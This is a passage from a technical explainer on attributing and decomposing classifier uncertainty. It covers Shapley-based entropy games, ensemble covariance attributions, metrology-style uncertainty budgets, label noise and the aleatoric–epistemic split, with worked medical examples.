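Someone who knows no features still knows the base rate, so this game starts from $H(Y)$, the entropy of the outcome in the whole population. Its shares add up to $H(Y|x) - H(Y)$. The first game's shares add up to $H(Y|x) - H(Y|X)$, where $H(Y|X)$ is the average entropy given all features.

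The difference can change which feature gets the credit. Suppose that half of all scans are sharp and, independently, half show a shadow. On a sharp scan, the probability of cancer is 0.9 with a shadow and 0.1 without. On a blurred scan, it is 0.6 with a shadow and 0.4 without. For a patient whose sharp scan shows a shadow, the Shapley values are:

| What $v$ measures | Sharpness | Shadow | Sum |
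|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of cancer | 0.075 | 0.325 | 0.400 |
| Average entropy ($v_{H^*}$) | −0.174 | 0 | −0.174 |
| Entropy from known features ($v_H$) | −0.119 | −0.249 | −0.368 |

The shadow accounts for most of the prediction, but it gets no share in the average-entropy game because the diagnosis is, on average, equally uncertain for patients with and without a shadow. It gets the larger share in the other game because knowing about the shadow makes the diagnosis easier to predict. The average-entropy game is therefore the one to use for explaining why this patient is a clearer case than others, while the other game is better for deciding which examination to pay for.

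The two totals can have opposite signs. If 30% of patients have cancer, the base-rate entropy is 0.611. If the average entropy is 0.5, a patient with an entropy of 0.55 is 0.061 below the base-rate entropy and 0.05 above the average. An explanation that shows coloured bars without the starting point could mislead people about whether the prediction for this patient is more or less uncertain than usual.

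The average-entropy game is easier to compute because it needs only the trained classifier. The other game requires class probabilities for every subset of features, which a classifier that accepts only full records doesn't provide. Il Idrissi and colleagues face the same problem when they attribute the width of prediction intervals for numerical outcomes. Their exact method trains a new model for each subset of features, which means 1,024 models for ten features.

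### Features that go together

To find the average entropy when only some features are known, a program fills in the unknown features with values from other records, runs the classifier and averages the results. In a 2026 discussion of Shapley values, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes two ways of choosing these values. The observational way draws them from records that match on the known features, while the interventional way draws them from the whole population.

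Suppose a classifier's entropy is 0.6 for blurred scans and 0.2 for sharp ones. Half the patients attend a clinic whose old scanner blurs every scan, and the other half attend one where every scan is sharp. The record includes the clinic, but the classifier ignores it. For a patient with a blurred scan, the entropy is 0.2 above the average of 0.4. The interventional method attributes the whole 0.2 to the blur. The observational method attributes 0.1 to the blur and 0.1 to the clinic, because knowing the clinic is enough to know that the scan is blurred.

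An engineer checking which inputs the classifier uses would want the interventional answer, but a hospital looking for the faulty equipment might learn more from the observational one. Neither method can establish that the scanner caused the blur. The interventional method also runs the classifier on nonexistent records, in this case sharp scans from the clinic with the old scanner. This is harmless if the classifier ignores the clinic, but otherwise its output for such records may be meaningless. Watson and colleagues leave the choice to the user and advise caution when the filled-in records are unlike real ones.

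### Covariances between explanations

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) measures uncertainty by the variance of an ensemble's outputs. Variance involves squares and products of the members' outputs, so features can affect it in pairs as well as individually.

Let $R_{im}$ be the score that an ordinary attribution method gives feature $i$ for the prediction of member $m$, and suppose that each member's scores add up to its output $y_m$. The product of two members' outputs is then the sum of the products of their scores, with one term for every pair of features. Bley and colleagues attribute each product to the pair of features it came from. The variance is a weighted sum of products of outputs, and adding up the terms with the same weights gives the covariances of the scores across members:

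$$s^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (y_m-\bar y)^2 = \sum_i\sum_j Cov_m(R_i, R_j)$$

Any attribution method can supply the scores. CovGI uses Gradient × Input, which multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the output with respect to that feature. CovLRP uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it at each unit according to how much each incoming signal contributed.

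Take an ensemble of two linear models with weights (2, 1) and (1, 3), and an input of (1, 1). The outputs are 3 and 4, so the variance is 0.25. The scores are the weights times the input, and their covariances are:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Feature 2 | −0.5 | 1 |

The four entries add up to 0.25, as they should. The diagonal entries measure how much the models disagree about each feature's own effect. The off-diagonal entries are negative because the first model gives more weight to feature 1 and the second gives more to feature 2, so the disagreements partly cancel.

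A matrix is hard to read, especially for images. The matrix for a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit has 614,656 entries. Bley and colleagues therefore offer two ways to reduce the matrix to one score per feature. One keeps only the diagonal, which gives scores of 0.25 and 1. The other splits each interaction equally between its two features, which gives −0.25 and 0.5.

The second set of scores is also a set of Shapley values. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari, 2016) derives this for the assets in an investment portfolio. When an asset joins a portfolio, the variance rises by the asset's own variance plus twice its covariance with each asset already there. Each other asset is already there in half of all possible orders, so on average each covariance counts once. The average increase, which is the asset's Shapley value, therefore equals its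 covariance with the total return. An asset that offsets the risk of the others can get a negative share, as feature 1 does in the example.

These are Shapley values of a different game from the entropy games. An unknown feature drops out of each member's sum, so it doesn't need a filled-in value. But this makes zero the baseline. In CovGI, a feature whose value is zero gets a score of zero. If the data has been rescaled so that the average is zero, CovGI attributes no uncertainty to age for a patient of average age. Bley and colleagues ran into the same problem with CovLRP in a study of electricity prices, and worked around it by replacing each input $x$ with four shifted copies ($1-x$, $1+x$, $2-x$ and $2+x$), which can't all be zero.

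The formula also assumes that each member's scores add up to its output. Layer-wise relevance propagation can assign some of the output to the network's bias terms, which are constants that belong to no feature, and the covariances then miss part of the variance.

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, apply the method to classifiers by using the variance of the predicted class's probability. They point out that the method isn't valid with attribution methods that rely on random sampling, including common approximations of Shapley values. The sampling errors differ between members, so they look like disagreement.

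The covariance method explains only epistemic uncertainty, because variance between members reflects only their disagreement. If every member gives a patient a 50% chance of cancer, the variance is zero and the method assigns no uncertainty to any input.

### Reading a score as a strength

The diagonal scores don't divide the total uncertainty among the features. Feature 2 alone has a score of 1, and the scores add up to 1.25, five times the total uncertainty of 0.25. With weights of (1, 1) and (2, 2), the disagreements would reinforce each other instead of partly cancelling, and the diagonal scores would add up to only half the total uncertainty. Because the ratio of summed scores to total uncertainty changes from case to case, a larger diagonal score for one patient than for another doesn't show that the feature makes the first patient's prediction less certain.

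With weights of (2, 1) and (1, 2), both models output 3 for the input (1, 1). The variance is zero, yet each feature has a diagonal score of 0.25. This can easily happen in practice. If two blood tests always agree in the training data, training determines the sum of their weights but not how to divide it, so the models may divide it differently. The diagonal then shows uncertainty about both tests even though there is none about the prediction. These scores are still partly useful, because the models would disagree about a new patient whose tests gave different results. For the input (2, 0), they would output 4 and 2, with a variance of 1.

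Diagonal scores also depend on how the data is divided into features. Merging the two features in the original example would give a diagonal score of 0.25 instead of 1.25. Redistributed scores avoid this problem because a merged feature's score is always the sum of the separate scores. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues show that this holds when Shapley values divide variance, but not in general, and not even when they divide standard deviation. With an entropy game, the share of uncertainty assigned to a tumour in an image may therefore depend on whether the program treats the tumour as one region or as hundreds of pixels.

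Redistributed scores add up to the variance, but they don't measure how much the uncertainty would fall if new training data settled a feature's weight. In the original example, feature 2 has a score of 0.5. If new data led both models to give it a weight of 2, their outputs would be 4 and 3, and the variance would still be 0.25. Settling the weight of feature 1 at 1.5 instead would raise the variance to 1, because the models' disagreement about feature 1 would no longer offset their disagreement about feature 2. The new data would have to settle both weights to reduce the variance.

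This matters when people try to act on a named source of uncertainty. Feature 2 is the main source in both summaries, and the arithmetic is correct, but fixing that source alone achieves nothing. The problem is visible in the full matrix, where large negative off-diagonal entries show that the features offset each other. Yet in tests by Bley and colleagues, the diagonal was better than the redistributed scores at ranking features by how much their removal reduced the variance. They suggest that the interactions hold only near the original input and become unreliable as more features are removed.

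### Several outputs at once

Some classifiers make several linked decisions, such as whether a tumour has spread and whether the patient will need chemotherapy. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 50% for each. If the two answers are independent, there are four equally likely combinations, and the entropy is 1.386 nats. If the answers are always the same, there are only two, and the entropy is 0.693 nats. A feature that determines which of these situations applies has a large effect on the overall uncertainty but none on the uncertainty about either answer on its own.

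Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, show that attribution output by output gives such a feature a score of zero. They extend the average-entropy game to three levels:

- The marginal level attributes the entropy of each output separately.
- The sequential level attributes the entropy that remains in each output once the earlier outputs are known.
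- The joint level attributes the entropy of all the outputs together.

A feature's sequential shares add up to its joint share, because the joint entropy is the entropy of the first output, plus the entropy of the second given the first, and so on. The sum of the feature's marginal shares minus its joint share is its dependence share, which measures its effect on the dependence between outputs. In the tumour example, a feature that makes the answers always agree has marginal shares of zero and a negative joint share, so its dependence share is positive.

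Koenen and colleagues check this on artificial data with four outputs and four features whose roles are known. The first feature affects only the average outputs, and its share is zero at every level. The fourth affects only the correlation between outputs. Its share is zero at the marginal level, but it has the largest negative share at the sequential level. In a forecast of bicycle rentals for eight periods of one weekend day, the morning temperature reduced the uncertainty of the forecast as a whole but strengthened the dependence between periods.

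Earlier methods had this limitation for a mathematical reason. In *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) prove that any method that attributes a list of outputs and has Shapley's four properties must treat each output separately. Koenen and colleagues avoid this restriction by combining the outputs into a single number, the joint entropy, and then dividing that number among the inputs.

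The sequential shares depend on the order of the outputs. This is reasonable for a forecast, whose outputs are ordered in time, but the tumour classifier's outputs have no obvious order. Its joint and dependence shares would be the same in either order. A classifier that makes only one decision per patient doesn't need the hierarchy, since ordinary entropy already covers all of its classes.

### Costs and meanings compared

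| Method | What a positive score means | Treatment of correlated features | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy (Watson and colleagues) | The feature's value goes with above-average entropy, averaged over orders | Depends on how unknown features are filled in | Many classifier runs per patient |
| Entropy from known features (Watson and colleagues) | Learning the value makes the outcome harder to predict, averaged over orders | Correlated features share the credit | Class probabilities for every subset of features |
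| Covariance, diagonal (Bley and colleagues) | Members disagree about the feature's own effect | Can be high for near-duplicates even if the members' outputs agree | One explanation per member |
| Covariance, redistributed (Bley and colleagues) | The feature's score tends to be higher in members with higher outputs | Disagreements about near-duplicates can cancel | One explanation per member |
| Joint entropy (Koenen and colleagues) | The feature's value goes with above-average entropy for all outputs together | Depends on how unknown features are filled in | Many runs, and often many simulated outputs per run |

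The covariance method needs by far the least computation. An ensemble of ten needs ten ordinary explanations, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of members. For exact Shapley values, each additional feature doubles the number of subsets. With 40 features, there are over 500 billion subsets to consider for each feature. The formula gives most weight to very small and very large subsets, so Watson and colleagues calculate that about 0.1% of the subsets carry half the total weight. That is still more than 500 million subsets, and reaching 90% of the weight takes just over half of all subsets. In practice, programs draw a random sample of subsets and accept some error.

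The difficulty also depends on the model. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) analyses it separately for different kinds of model, including decision trees and neural networks, and for different ways of handling unknown features. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) presents an exact method for one kind of Gaussian process, a model that outputs a probability distribution over functions. The method's running time grows only with the square of the number of features. Its Shapley values divide up the prediction, and their covariance matrix describes how uncertain each share is.

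Koenen and colleagues reduced the computation needed to explain an electricity forecast by combining 87 inputs into six groups, which left 64 subsets to evaluate. For each subset, they filled in the missing inputs 25 times and simulated 1,000 possible forecasts each time, for a total of 1.6 million simulations per explanation. Even then, two standard ways of estimating entropy from the simulations gave substantially different results for one of the two forecasting models.

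## Tracing uncertainty to measurement noise, label noise and confusable classes

A high uncertainty score for a blood test doesn't show whether the laboratory's instrument is imprecise or the patient's result is borderline. Telling these apart requires knowing how large the instrument's errors usually are, and the classifier doesn't contain that information. Metrology, the science of measurement, has a standard way of using this information.

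### The uncertainty budget

An uncertainty budget is a table of the sources of error in a measurement and how much each contributes to the total. Each source has a standard uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of the errors it causes. Technicians estimate some of these by repeating the measurement, and take others from calibration certificates, manufacturers' specifications or expert judgement. Piano (2026), in *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty*, gives this budget for a length of 50 mm:

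| Source | Standard uncertainty (mm) | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.015 | 0.000225 | 67.6% |
| Repeatability | 0.010 | 0.000100 | 30.0% |
| Resolution | 0.0029 | 0.000008 | 2.4% |

The variances of independent errors add up, here to 0.000333, and the square root of the sum is the combined standard uncertainty, 0.018 mm. Doubling it gives a roughly 95% interval for the length, 50.00 ± 0.036 mm. The percentages are shares of the variance, not of the interval's width, so removing the repeatability error would narrow the interval by only 16%.

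If a result depends on several readings, the law of propagation of uncertainty converts each reading's error into an effect on the result:

$$u^2(Y) = \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 u^2(x_i)$$

Sensitivity analysis uses the same kind of slope, but here the slope is multiplied by the size of the actual error. The products all have the units of the result, so sources measured in years and in millimetres can be compared. If two errors have a common cause, such as a change in room temperature, the formula needs an extra covariance term.

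An uncertainty budget can include only the sources somebody has thought of. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which sets the international rules, warns in its *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) that leaving out an important source can lead to wrong decisions about whether a product meets its specification.

### Standard uncertainty for a class label

Errors in a measured length have a standard deviation, but errors in a diagnosis don't, because there is no distance between categories such as "cancer" and "healthy". The international rules on measurement uncertainty barely cover categorical results. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, propose treating a classifier's list of class probabilities as the counterpart of the probability distribution for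 a measured length. A single statistic for how spread out those probabilities are then serves as the counterpart of standard uncertainty.

Entropy is the usual choice, but there are several others. Bilson and colleagues compare them on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Class probabilities | Entropy | Variation ratio | Coefficient of nominal variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5, then five classes at 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
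| 0.5, 0.46, then four classes at 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The variation ratio depends only on the probability of the leading class, so it is the same in the last two rows. The coefficient of nominal variation measures how far the probabilities are from being equal. Entropy is much lower in the last row than in the row above because only two classes are still plausible, even though the leading class is harder to pick out. The best statistic therefore depends on whether the user needs a single answer or a shortlist. Bilson and colleagues recommend passing the whole list of probabilities to any further calculation, because the list can't usually be recovered from a single statistic.

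Their framework recognises five sources of uncertainty: errors in the training data (including its labels), overlap between classes, the choice of model, the estimated weights, and errors in the new input. It combines them into one list of probabilities without giving each source a percentage, and those probabilities may not reflect every source. In a study of heart rhythms recorded by wearable sensors, Bilson and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout, which ignored the choice of model. It also didn't explicitly model errors in the sensor readings, because doing so would have taken too much computation. Low uncertainty in that study is therefore not evidence that a sensor was working well.

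They did include measurement error when classifying land in Scotland from satellite images. The main source of error was haze in the atmosphere, so they corrected each image 25 times, using different plausible amounts of haze. The classifier mislabelled 1.2% of pixels in images from the year it was trained on and 5.7% in images from the following year, and its uncertainty rose too. But these pixels were easy to classify because the team, which took its labels from existing maps, kept only the 4.7% of the area where the land type had stayed the same for three years and an earlier classifier had been more than 95% confident.

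### A budget for a classifier

Although a class label has no standard deviation, the probability of a class does, so an engineer can draw up a budget for the probability. Consider a logistic regression with a weight of 2 for lump size and 0.5 for a blood test. The standard uncertainties of the two measurements are 0.3 and 1.0, in whatever units the classifier uses. The slope of the cancer probability $p$ with respect to a feature with weight $w_i$ is $p(1-p)w_i$, so at $p = 0.5$ each weight is multiplied by 0.25:

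| Source | Effect on the probability | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lump size | 0.25 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.0225 | 59% |
| Blood test | 0.25 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.125 | 0.0156 | 41% |

The total variance is 0.0381, which gives a standard deviation of 0.195. The blood test has the larger error, but lump size contributes more because its weight is four times as large. Halving the error in lump size would reduce the standard deviation to 0.146, slightly lower than the 0.15 that a perfect blood test would give. If the two errors always rose and fell together, the covariance term would roughly double the total variance, to 0.0756.

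At a probability of 0.99, $p(1-p)$ is only 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth of its value at 0.5. The same measurement errors shift the log-odds by as much as before, but the logistic curve is almost flat near 1, so the standard deviation of the probability is only 0.008. The shares remain 59% and 41%. *Measurement Uncertainty* (2024) points out that a trained model's uncertainty changes with every input, whereas a physical instrument normally has one stated uncertainty for all future measurements.

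This budget is for the probability, not the entropy, whose slope is zero at $p = 0.5$. The two kinds of uncertainty can't simply be added. If the training records came from the same imprecise instruments, the classifier has already learned less extreme probabilities because of their errors, and adding the budget's variance would count those errors twice.

The law of propagation assumes that the classifier's output changes linearly over the range of the errors. This approximation is poor when the errors are large and the output curves over that range. At a probability of 0.9, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.07 and a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.04, although no probability can exceed 1. Calculating the interval in log-odds and converting its endpoints back to probabilities gives 0.65 to 0.98.

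A neural network usually has no such shortcut, so engineers use Monte Carlo propagation. They draw thousands of plausible sets of readings, run the classifier on each set, and measure the spread of the outputs. They can repeat the simulation with one source of error at a time to estimate each source's contribution, though in a nonlinear model the contributions may not add up to the total. The official supplement on the method, OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), also covers using Monte Carlo to check whether the simpler formula is good enough.

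Other researchers pass the whole distribution of errors through the network. *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation* (2024) does this for normally distributed errors, among others. *Unified Uncertainties* (2024) reports that, on artificial data, propagation estimated uncertainty better than a simple Monte Carlo method. In these experiments, noise in the inputs became epistemic uncertainty in the output, which blurs the usual division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

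### Wrong labels that look like overlapping classes

A laboratory can estimate a measurement error by repeating the test. Errors in the training labels are harder to trace because they affect everything the classifier learns. Suppose that clerks flip 20% of the labels at random in a two-class dataset. A true risk of $p$ then becomes an apparent risk of

$$\tilde p = 0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$$

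If every patient with a certain record has cancer, the true risk is 1 and the entropy should be zero. But the classifier learns a risk of 0.8, with an entropy of 0.50. Since $\tilde p$ can't go below 0.2 or above 0.8, a classifier that learned these labels accurately would never have an entropy below 0.50.

Now suppose a second hospital has perfect labels, but only 80% of its patients with this record have cancer. The two hospitals' files look the same, with 80 of every 100 such patients labelled "cancer". Any method that uses only the files and the classifier must therefore give the same answer for both, whether it calculates entropy, compares ensemble members or attributes uncertainty to features.

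More accurate labels would distinguish the two hospitals. If a panel of specialists re-examined 100 of these patients at each hospital, it would correct about 20 labels at the first and none at the second. A cheaper check is to have a second clerk label the same patients independently. If this clerk makes errors as often as the first, the two would disagree on about 32% of the patients at the first hospital, while two accurate clerks at the second would never disagree. This check fails if both clerks follow the same mistaken rule, because they would then make the same errors.

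Once a hospital knows the error rate, it can correct the risk: (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 1. The corrected risk is accurate only if the error rate is, and assuming a rate of 10% would give 0.875 instead.

Some methods try to find wrong labels without new evidence. *A Meta-heuristic Approach to Estimate and Explain Classifier Uncertainty* (Houston and Cosma, 2023) describes one called confident learning, which compares each label with the prediction of a model that wasn't trained on that record. If the classes barely overlap, a label that contradicts a confident prediction is probably wrong. But the prediction is 0.8 at both hospitals, so the method can't distinguish 20 clerical errors from 20 healthy patients.

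### Which classes the model confuses

Epistemic uncertainty can also be divided among the classes. A model that wavers between "healthy" and "mild disease" is less worrying than one that may be missing severe disease, but the total epistemic uncertainty can be the same. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, give each class $k$ the score

$$C_k = \frac{Var(p_k)}{2\mu_k}$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average probability of the class across ensemble members and $Var(p_k)$ is the variance of that probability. The formula comes from approximating the entropy near the average prediction by a quadratic. The second derivative of entropy with respect to $p_k$ is $-1/p_k$, and there are no terms that mix two classes, so the approximation splits into one part per class. The scores add up to approximately the epistemic part of the entropy.

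Here are two patients, each with predictions from an ensemble of two. The probabilities are for healthy, mild and severe, in that order:

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Epistemic total | Healthy | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0 |
| (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) | (0.60, 0.31, 0.09) | 0.021 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.016 |

The totals are nearly equal, but most of the second patient's uncertainty concerns severe disease. The variance alone would understate this because it can't exceed $\mu_k(1-\mu_k)$, which is always small for a class with a low average probability. Dividing the variance by $\mu_k$ corrects for that.

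With only two classes, the scores add little information. The two probabilities sum to one, so they have the same variance, and the class with the lower average probability always gets the higher score. The approximation is least reliable for rare classes, where a few unusual predictions can distort it. Toure and Stephens therefore provide a check based on how skewed the predictions are.

Their main experiment used 39,970 photographs of the retina, graded for eye disease caused by diabetes. Two of the four grades require treatment. The classifier made 30 random passes over each image, and a referral rule then chose which images to send to a specialist. The table shows what happened to the patients who needed treatment but weren't referred when the rule sent 20% of all images to a specialist:

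| Referral rule | Wrongly classed as not needing treatment | Summary over all referral rates (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher $C_k$ of the two serious grades | 30.2% | 0.285 |
| Total epistemic uncertainty | 33.9% | 0.436 |
| Entropy | 40.1% | 0.604 |
| Summed variance of the two serious grades | 40.9% | 0.650 |

Knowing which grades mattered can't explain the whole advantage, since the variance rule used the same information and did worst. But none of the ten rules in the experiment referred patients solely by their probability of a serious grade, an obvious alternative when the aim is to avoid missing serious cases. The lopsidedness check also rated the score as reliable for only 63% of images of the most severe grade, compared with over 94% for the two milder grades.

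The result depended on the method used to generate the predictions. With Monte Carlo dropout, the $C_k$ rule scored 0.419, hardly better than the 0.425 for total epistemic uncertainty. The best rule scored 0.197. It checks for pairs of classes, one serious and one not, whose probabilities move in opposite directions from pass to pass, a more direct sign that the model is confusing them. This rule also did best with an ensemble of five separately trained networks.

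### Describing why a case is hard

Houston and Cosma start from the patient's position among past cases. They calculate seven measures of difficulty, including:

- how mixed the diagnoses are among the most similar past patients
- how few past patients resemble this one
- how strongly some features suggest one class while others suggest another
- how close the patient is to the boundary between the classes

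A separate program sorts past cases with similar measures into overlapping groups and records how often the classifier was wrong in each group. For a new patient, it averages these error rates, giving more weight to the groups that fit the patient best.

On public medical datasets, mixed diagnoses among similar patients consistently predicted errors. An increase of one standard deviation in how mixed the diagnoses were multiplied the odds of an error by 1.8 to 3.0, depending on the classifier. Unfamiliarity did not predict errors consistently. Logistic regression made more errors on patients unlike those in the training data, three other classifiers made fewer, and the rest made about the same number.

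Houston and Cosma then tested the estimates on 4,559 patients with sepsis. They scored the estimates by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong decision gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one (0.5 is no better than guessing). For logistic regression, their method scored 0.79 and the classifier's own probabilities scored 0.72. The advantage almost disappeared for some of the more flexible models (0.75 against 0.74 for a neural network), and the method did worse than the classifier's probabilities for a support vector machine (0.61 against 0.71).

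They explain an estimate by using Shapley values to divide it among the seven measures. One patient's prediction was more certain than average mainly because similar patients had had similar outcomes, although some of the evidence conflicted. A doctor could probably follow this explanation more easily than an entropy, but Houston and Cosma didn't test it with users. The explanation also describes the separate program's estimate, not the classifier's own calculation. It can't settle the question of the two hospitals either, because the diagnoses of similar patients would be equally mixed at both.

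### Matching types of uncertainty to remedies

Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2022), in *Responsible model deployment via model-agnostic uncertainty learning*, go a step further and recommend what to do about the uncertainty. Their tool, Risk Advisor, works with any trained classifier. It trains ten additional models to predict whether the classifier will make a mistake, then calculates three scores from their predictions:

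| Score | Calculation | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Average entropy of the ten predictions | Pass the case to a person |
| Epistemic | Total entropy minus the aleatoric part | Collect more data of this kind |
| Model | Average predicted probability of a mistake | Use a more flexible classifier |

The scores overlap more than the table suggests. If the available features leave two diagnoses equally likely, the classifier will be wrong half the time, so the model score will be 0.5 even though no classifier could do better. Wrong labels cause a different problem. At the first hospital, a classifier that always predicts cancer for the record in question is always right, but 20% of its decisions count as mistakes because the labels in the files are wrong. Risk Advisor would treat these as noise and suggest passing the cases to a person. The hospital needs to correct its labels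 instead, which isn't one of the three remedies.

Lahoti and colleagues used only artificial data to test whether the scores identify the right source, because they had no reliable way of knowing what caused each error in real data. They created one dataset with unfamiliar cases, one with noise, and one with a curved boundary that a linear classifier couldn't fit. In each, the matching score was high in roughly the right region.

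They did test the data-collection remedy on real data. A logistic regression trained on heart patients from one US dataset was about 60% accurate on patients from other countries. Adding 20% of a reserve set of labelled cases, chosen for high epistemic uncertainty, raised this to about 90%. Choosing cases at random, by the classifier's own confidence, or by an older trust score raised it only to around 70%, even with 40% of the reserve.

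The epistemic score was less useful when the missing group was harder to recognise. Lahoti and colleagues removed all women from the training data for classifiers that predict income, then checked whether the score was higher for women than for men. The AUROC for this comparison was between 0.48 and 0.57, depending on the classifier, so the score barely distinguished women from men.

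## Can noise in the data be separated from the model's lack of knowledge?

A tool that recommends a different remedy for each kind of uncertainty, as Risk Advisor does, has to divide the total uncertainty correctly between them. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that may be uncertain about a photograph because its training data lacked that kind of object, or because something blocks the view. A person could probably name the object in the first case but not in the second, where the remedy is a new photograph. A hospital that confused the two kinds of uncertainty might repeat a good scan, or spend a year collecting records when the scanner was at fault.

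### The benchmark that started the dispute

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested nineteen ways of estimating uncertainty on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand. Twelve of the methods produce a spread of predictions for each image, so the entropy formula can split their uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

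Ranking the images by aleatoric uncertainty gave nearly the same order as ranking them by epistemic uncertainty, which would not happen if the two parts measured different things. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods, and de Jong and colleagues give 0.88 as the minimum. On ImageNet, it ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. Corrupting the ImageNet photographs should raise epistemic uncertainty in particular, but it barely lowered the correlation. The aleatoric part was also almost always better than the epistemic part at telling corrupted images from clean ones, even though the epistemic part is meant for this.

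Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is unavoidable. ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous photographs, so a classifier is trained on fewer of them and should have more epistemic uncertainty about them too. To estimate how much correlation this causes, Mucsányi and colleagues treated disagreement among human labellers as the true aleatoric uncertainty and compared it with the models' epistemic estimates. The correlation was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10, and they attribute any correlation beyond that to the decomposition formulas.

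These limits are rough. The comparison uses estimated epistemic uncertainty, so it counts any ambiguity mistakenly included in the estimates as unavoidable correlation. But human disagreement is a coarse measure with many tied images, which lowers the correlation. Still, only a very large error would turn 0.45 into 0.9.

Two unrelated estimators did much better. One was the entropy of a single ordinary network's predictions. The other, the Mahalanobis method, measures how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal representation. The two estimators' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15. The Mahalanobis method was also the best at detecting corrupted images, but it had been trained on corruptions of exactly that severity, and its advantage disappeared on stronger ones.

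### Limits of the entropy formula

Part of the problem is mutual information itself, the quantity that the epistemic part estimates. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) summarises several objections to it, and simple arithmetic illustrates two of them.

One objection is that the measure of epistemic uncertainty isn't highest when the model has no information. Suppose a very large ensemble's cancer probabilities for one patient are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The total uncertainty is 0.693, the maximum for two classes, but the formula classes 0.5 of it as aleatoric and only 0.193 as epistemic. If half the members gave a probability of 1 and the other half 0, all 0.693 would be epistemic. The 0.5 in the first case is reasonable as the average noise to expect if every risk is equally plausible, but it isn't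 based on any information about the actual noise.

The other objection is that equally large disagreements get different scores depending on the probabilities involved. Two members that put the risk at 40% and 60% have an epistemic part of 0.020, while two that put it at 1% and 21%, also 20 percentage points apart, have an epistemic part of 0.062. Toure and Stephens defend this behaviour because a measure without it gives too little weight to disagreement about rare classes.

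Grünefeld and colleagues use variance instead of entropy. For a class with probability $p$, the average of $p(1-p)$ across members is the aleatoric part, and the variance of $p$ is the epistemic part. Both pairs of members then get the same epistemic score, 0.01. But the first problem remains, because the epistemic part for the uninformed ensemble is 0.083 out of a total of 0.25, so the formula still attributes two-thirds of the uncertainty to noise.

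Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, found a further constraint, which comes from using a limited number of members. Their argument for two classes goes as follows:

1. Suppose that every member is completely certain, so the aleatoric part is zero. With five members, the share voting for cancer can only be 0, 1/5, 2/5 and so on. The epistemic part can therefore only be 0, 0.500 or 0.673.
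2. To get a value in between, at least one member has to be unsure, which adds to the aleatoric part.
3. If two members are unsure, shifting a little probability from one to the other can make both predictions more extreme overall without changing the average. The total stays the same and the aleatoric part falls.
4. Repeating this leaves at most one unsure member. That arrangement has the smallest aleatoric part possible for the given total.

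With $N$ members, the one unsure member contributes at most $\ln 2/N$, or 0.139 for an ensemble of five. The constraint therefore applies only when the aleatoric part is small, but that is the usual situation for a confident classifier. Consider a patient whose average predicted risk is 2%, with the members disagreeing as strongly as that average allows:

| Ensemble | Predicted risks | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
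|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 members | Four at 0%, one at 10% | 0.098 | 0.065 | 0.033 |
| 50 members | Forty-nine at 0%, one at 100% | 0.098 | 0 | 0.098 |

In the small ensemble, the aleatoric part is twice the epistemic part, even though four members are certain and only one disagrees. The same calculation shows that with five members and two classes, the aleatoric part is always larger if the average risk is below about 7%. With fifty members, this threshold drops to about 0.1%. In cancer screening, where most patients have a low risk, a five-member ensemble would attribute most of the uncertainty to noise for nearly everyone, whatever the real cause.

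Christensen and colleagues proved where the boundary lies only for two classes, though their simulations support it for more. They also trained networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits. Larger networks made more confident predictions, and the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20%. Adding ensemble members raised that share, even after correcting for how small ensembles tend to underestimate the epistemic part. It also made both parts more useful for detecting images from classes left out of the training data. But the entanglement between the two parts showed no clear trend, so the limit on small ensembles is probably not the whole explanation for the correlations in the benchmark.

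### Mistakes that every member shares

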